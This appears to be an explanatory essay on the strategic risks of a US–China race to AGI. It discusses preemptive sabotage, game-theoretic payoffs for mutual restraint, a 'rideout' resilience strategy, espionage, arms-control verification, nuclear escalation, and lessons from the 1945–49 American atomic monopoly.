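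They see three ways for a leader to avoid this danger, but consider none promising. Its rivals might not understand how important AI is, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. The leader might hide its project, although its power use, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

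China might also be content to come second. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could let American companies make the discoveries, steal or copy them, and put them to better use. They might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government that thinks this way does not believe the winner gains a decisive advantage, so Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover it. Their conclusion therefore applies most strongly to governments that agree with Aschenbrenner.

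Katzke and Futerman think governments that do agree with him would still prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too.

The result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above 1 in 2. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, advocates of racing rank racing alone above mutual restraint, so they think a country should race whatever its rival does. The dispute is mainly about whether the winner would benefit from winning or face a war, an AI it could not control, or a takeover of its own government by whoever controlled the AI.

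### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the race to AGI, whoever is ahead. Their RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April, draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to slow AI progress or rely on being first for its security.

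Backup infrastructure and military countermeasures both reduce the incentive to attack. An attacker gains little from sabotage if spare data centres and power supplies limit the delay to a few weeks. A country also has less reason to fight before its rival's future weapons arrive if it expects to be able to counter them. In Fearon's model, such countermeasures keep down p₂, the rival's chance of winning a later war.

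A country could combine this approach with fast following, letting others make the expensive discoveries and then copying them. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could let countries that lose the initial sprint pull ahead later.

The strategy of countering each new weapon would fail if AI progress compounded faster than followers could adapt. Suppose a countermeasure takes a year to build. If the leader introduces a new generation of weapons every two years, the follower is exposed half the time. But if successive generations last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, the countermeasure to the third generation arrives six months after the leader has replaced those weapons.

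This objection has most force against software, because the leader would still need time to build each new generation of drones.

Resilience costs money before anyone attacks, and Mueller warns that an attacker can target whichever weak points remain. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may not want to pay for spare power supplies that their competitors do without.

### Spying, alliances, treaties and bigger arsenals

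A rival that finds sabotage too dangerous can steal the leader's work instead, and copying the finished model would save it the whole cost of training. Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves the leader with a dilemma, since rivals that can steal its models will keep up, and rivals that can't may attack. Spies can also calm a crisis by reporting that no breakthrough is close. A spy in the leader's laboratory may be the rival's best source of such evidence, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what runs inside it.

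Countries that fear the same leader can also pool their resources. Three countries that each have 40 per cent of the leader's computing power would together have 120 per cent of it. But they would have to trust one another with their best models, and the leader can offer one of them a better deal. Even allies may decide to rely on themselves. Britain helped build the first atomic bombs, but a 1946 American law cut it off from nuclear secrets, and it tested its own bomb in 1952.

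Treaties could limit the race if each side could check that the other was complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and inspections thorough enough to distinguish the two uses would reveal valuable secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies should at least agree to keep military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, because they expect such a project to look very different from civilian AI.

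Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes in the same collection that inspectors account for most of a country's computing power and reduce the unexplained remainder to an acceptable level. Even a small remainder could matter. If a country had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could not account for 2 per cent of them, the remainder would be 200,000 chips, about the size of the cluster on which xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025.

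A nuclear-armed rival could build more warheads and let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a more desperate rival could also threaten to explode a stockpile hidden in a remote place, which might wreck the world's climate. Missile defence could not stop the explosion. The leader could therefore end up less safe than before it gained its lead.

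### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Yet during those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost 11 months.

One reason is that the United States had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that none was assembled. In early 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb.

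Using the bombs might not have won the war either. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. But it expected that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe, and did not think the bombing alone would make the Soviet government surrender.

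The American government also chose not to try. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. When the Soviet Union rejected the plan, Truman did not threaten war to impose it. American officials thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

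By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. The United States still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs can't fully explain its restraint.

The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic monopoly with spies, a crash programme to build its own bomb, and a large army within reach of Western Europe. It had no good way to attack American bomb factories, whereas China could attack American data centres with hackers or missiles. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a leader may fail to turn a real edge into dominance, but weaker evidence that a rival will let it try. A future leader might also be less restrained than the United States was in the 1940s, or use AI to build its weapons much faster.

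### When the leader is most exposed

A leader may be in the most danger when rivals can see its edge but the leader can't yet use it. The rivals have a reason to act, and if the leader strikes first, it can't stop them from retaliating. Even a 5 per cent chance of attack each year adds up to about 14 per cent over three years.

The leader could try to shorten this period, but it would still need time to build thousands of interceptors or submarine sensors. It could also try to hide its progress, although rivals would still see the data centres and might assume the worst about what was inside.

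A leading country could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Mueller advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That is difficult in the United States, where AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous changes. Leaving rivals' nuclear deterrents intact would reassure them more, but the leader would then give up the decisive military advantage it was racing to gain.
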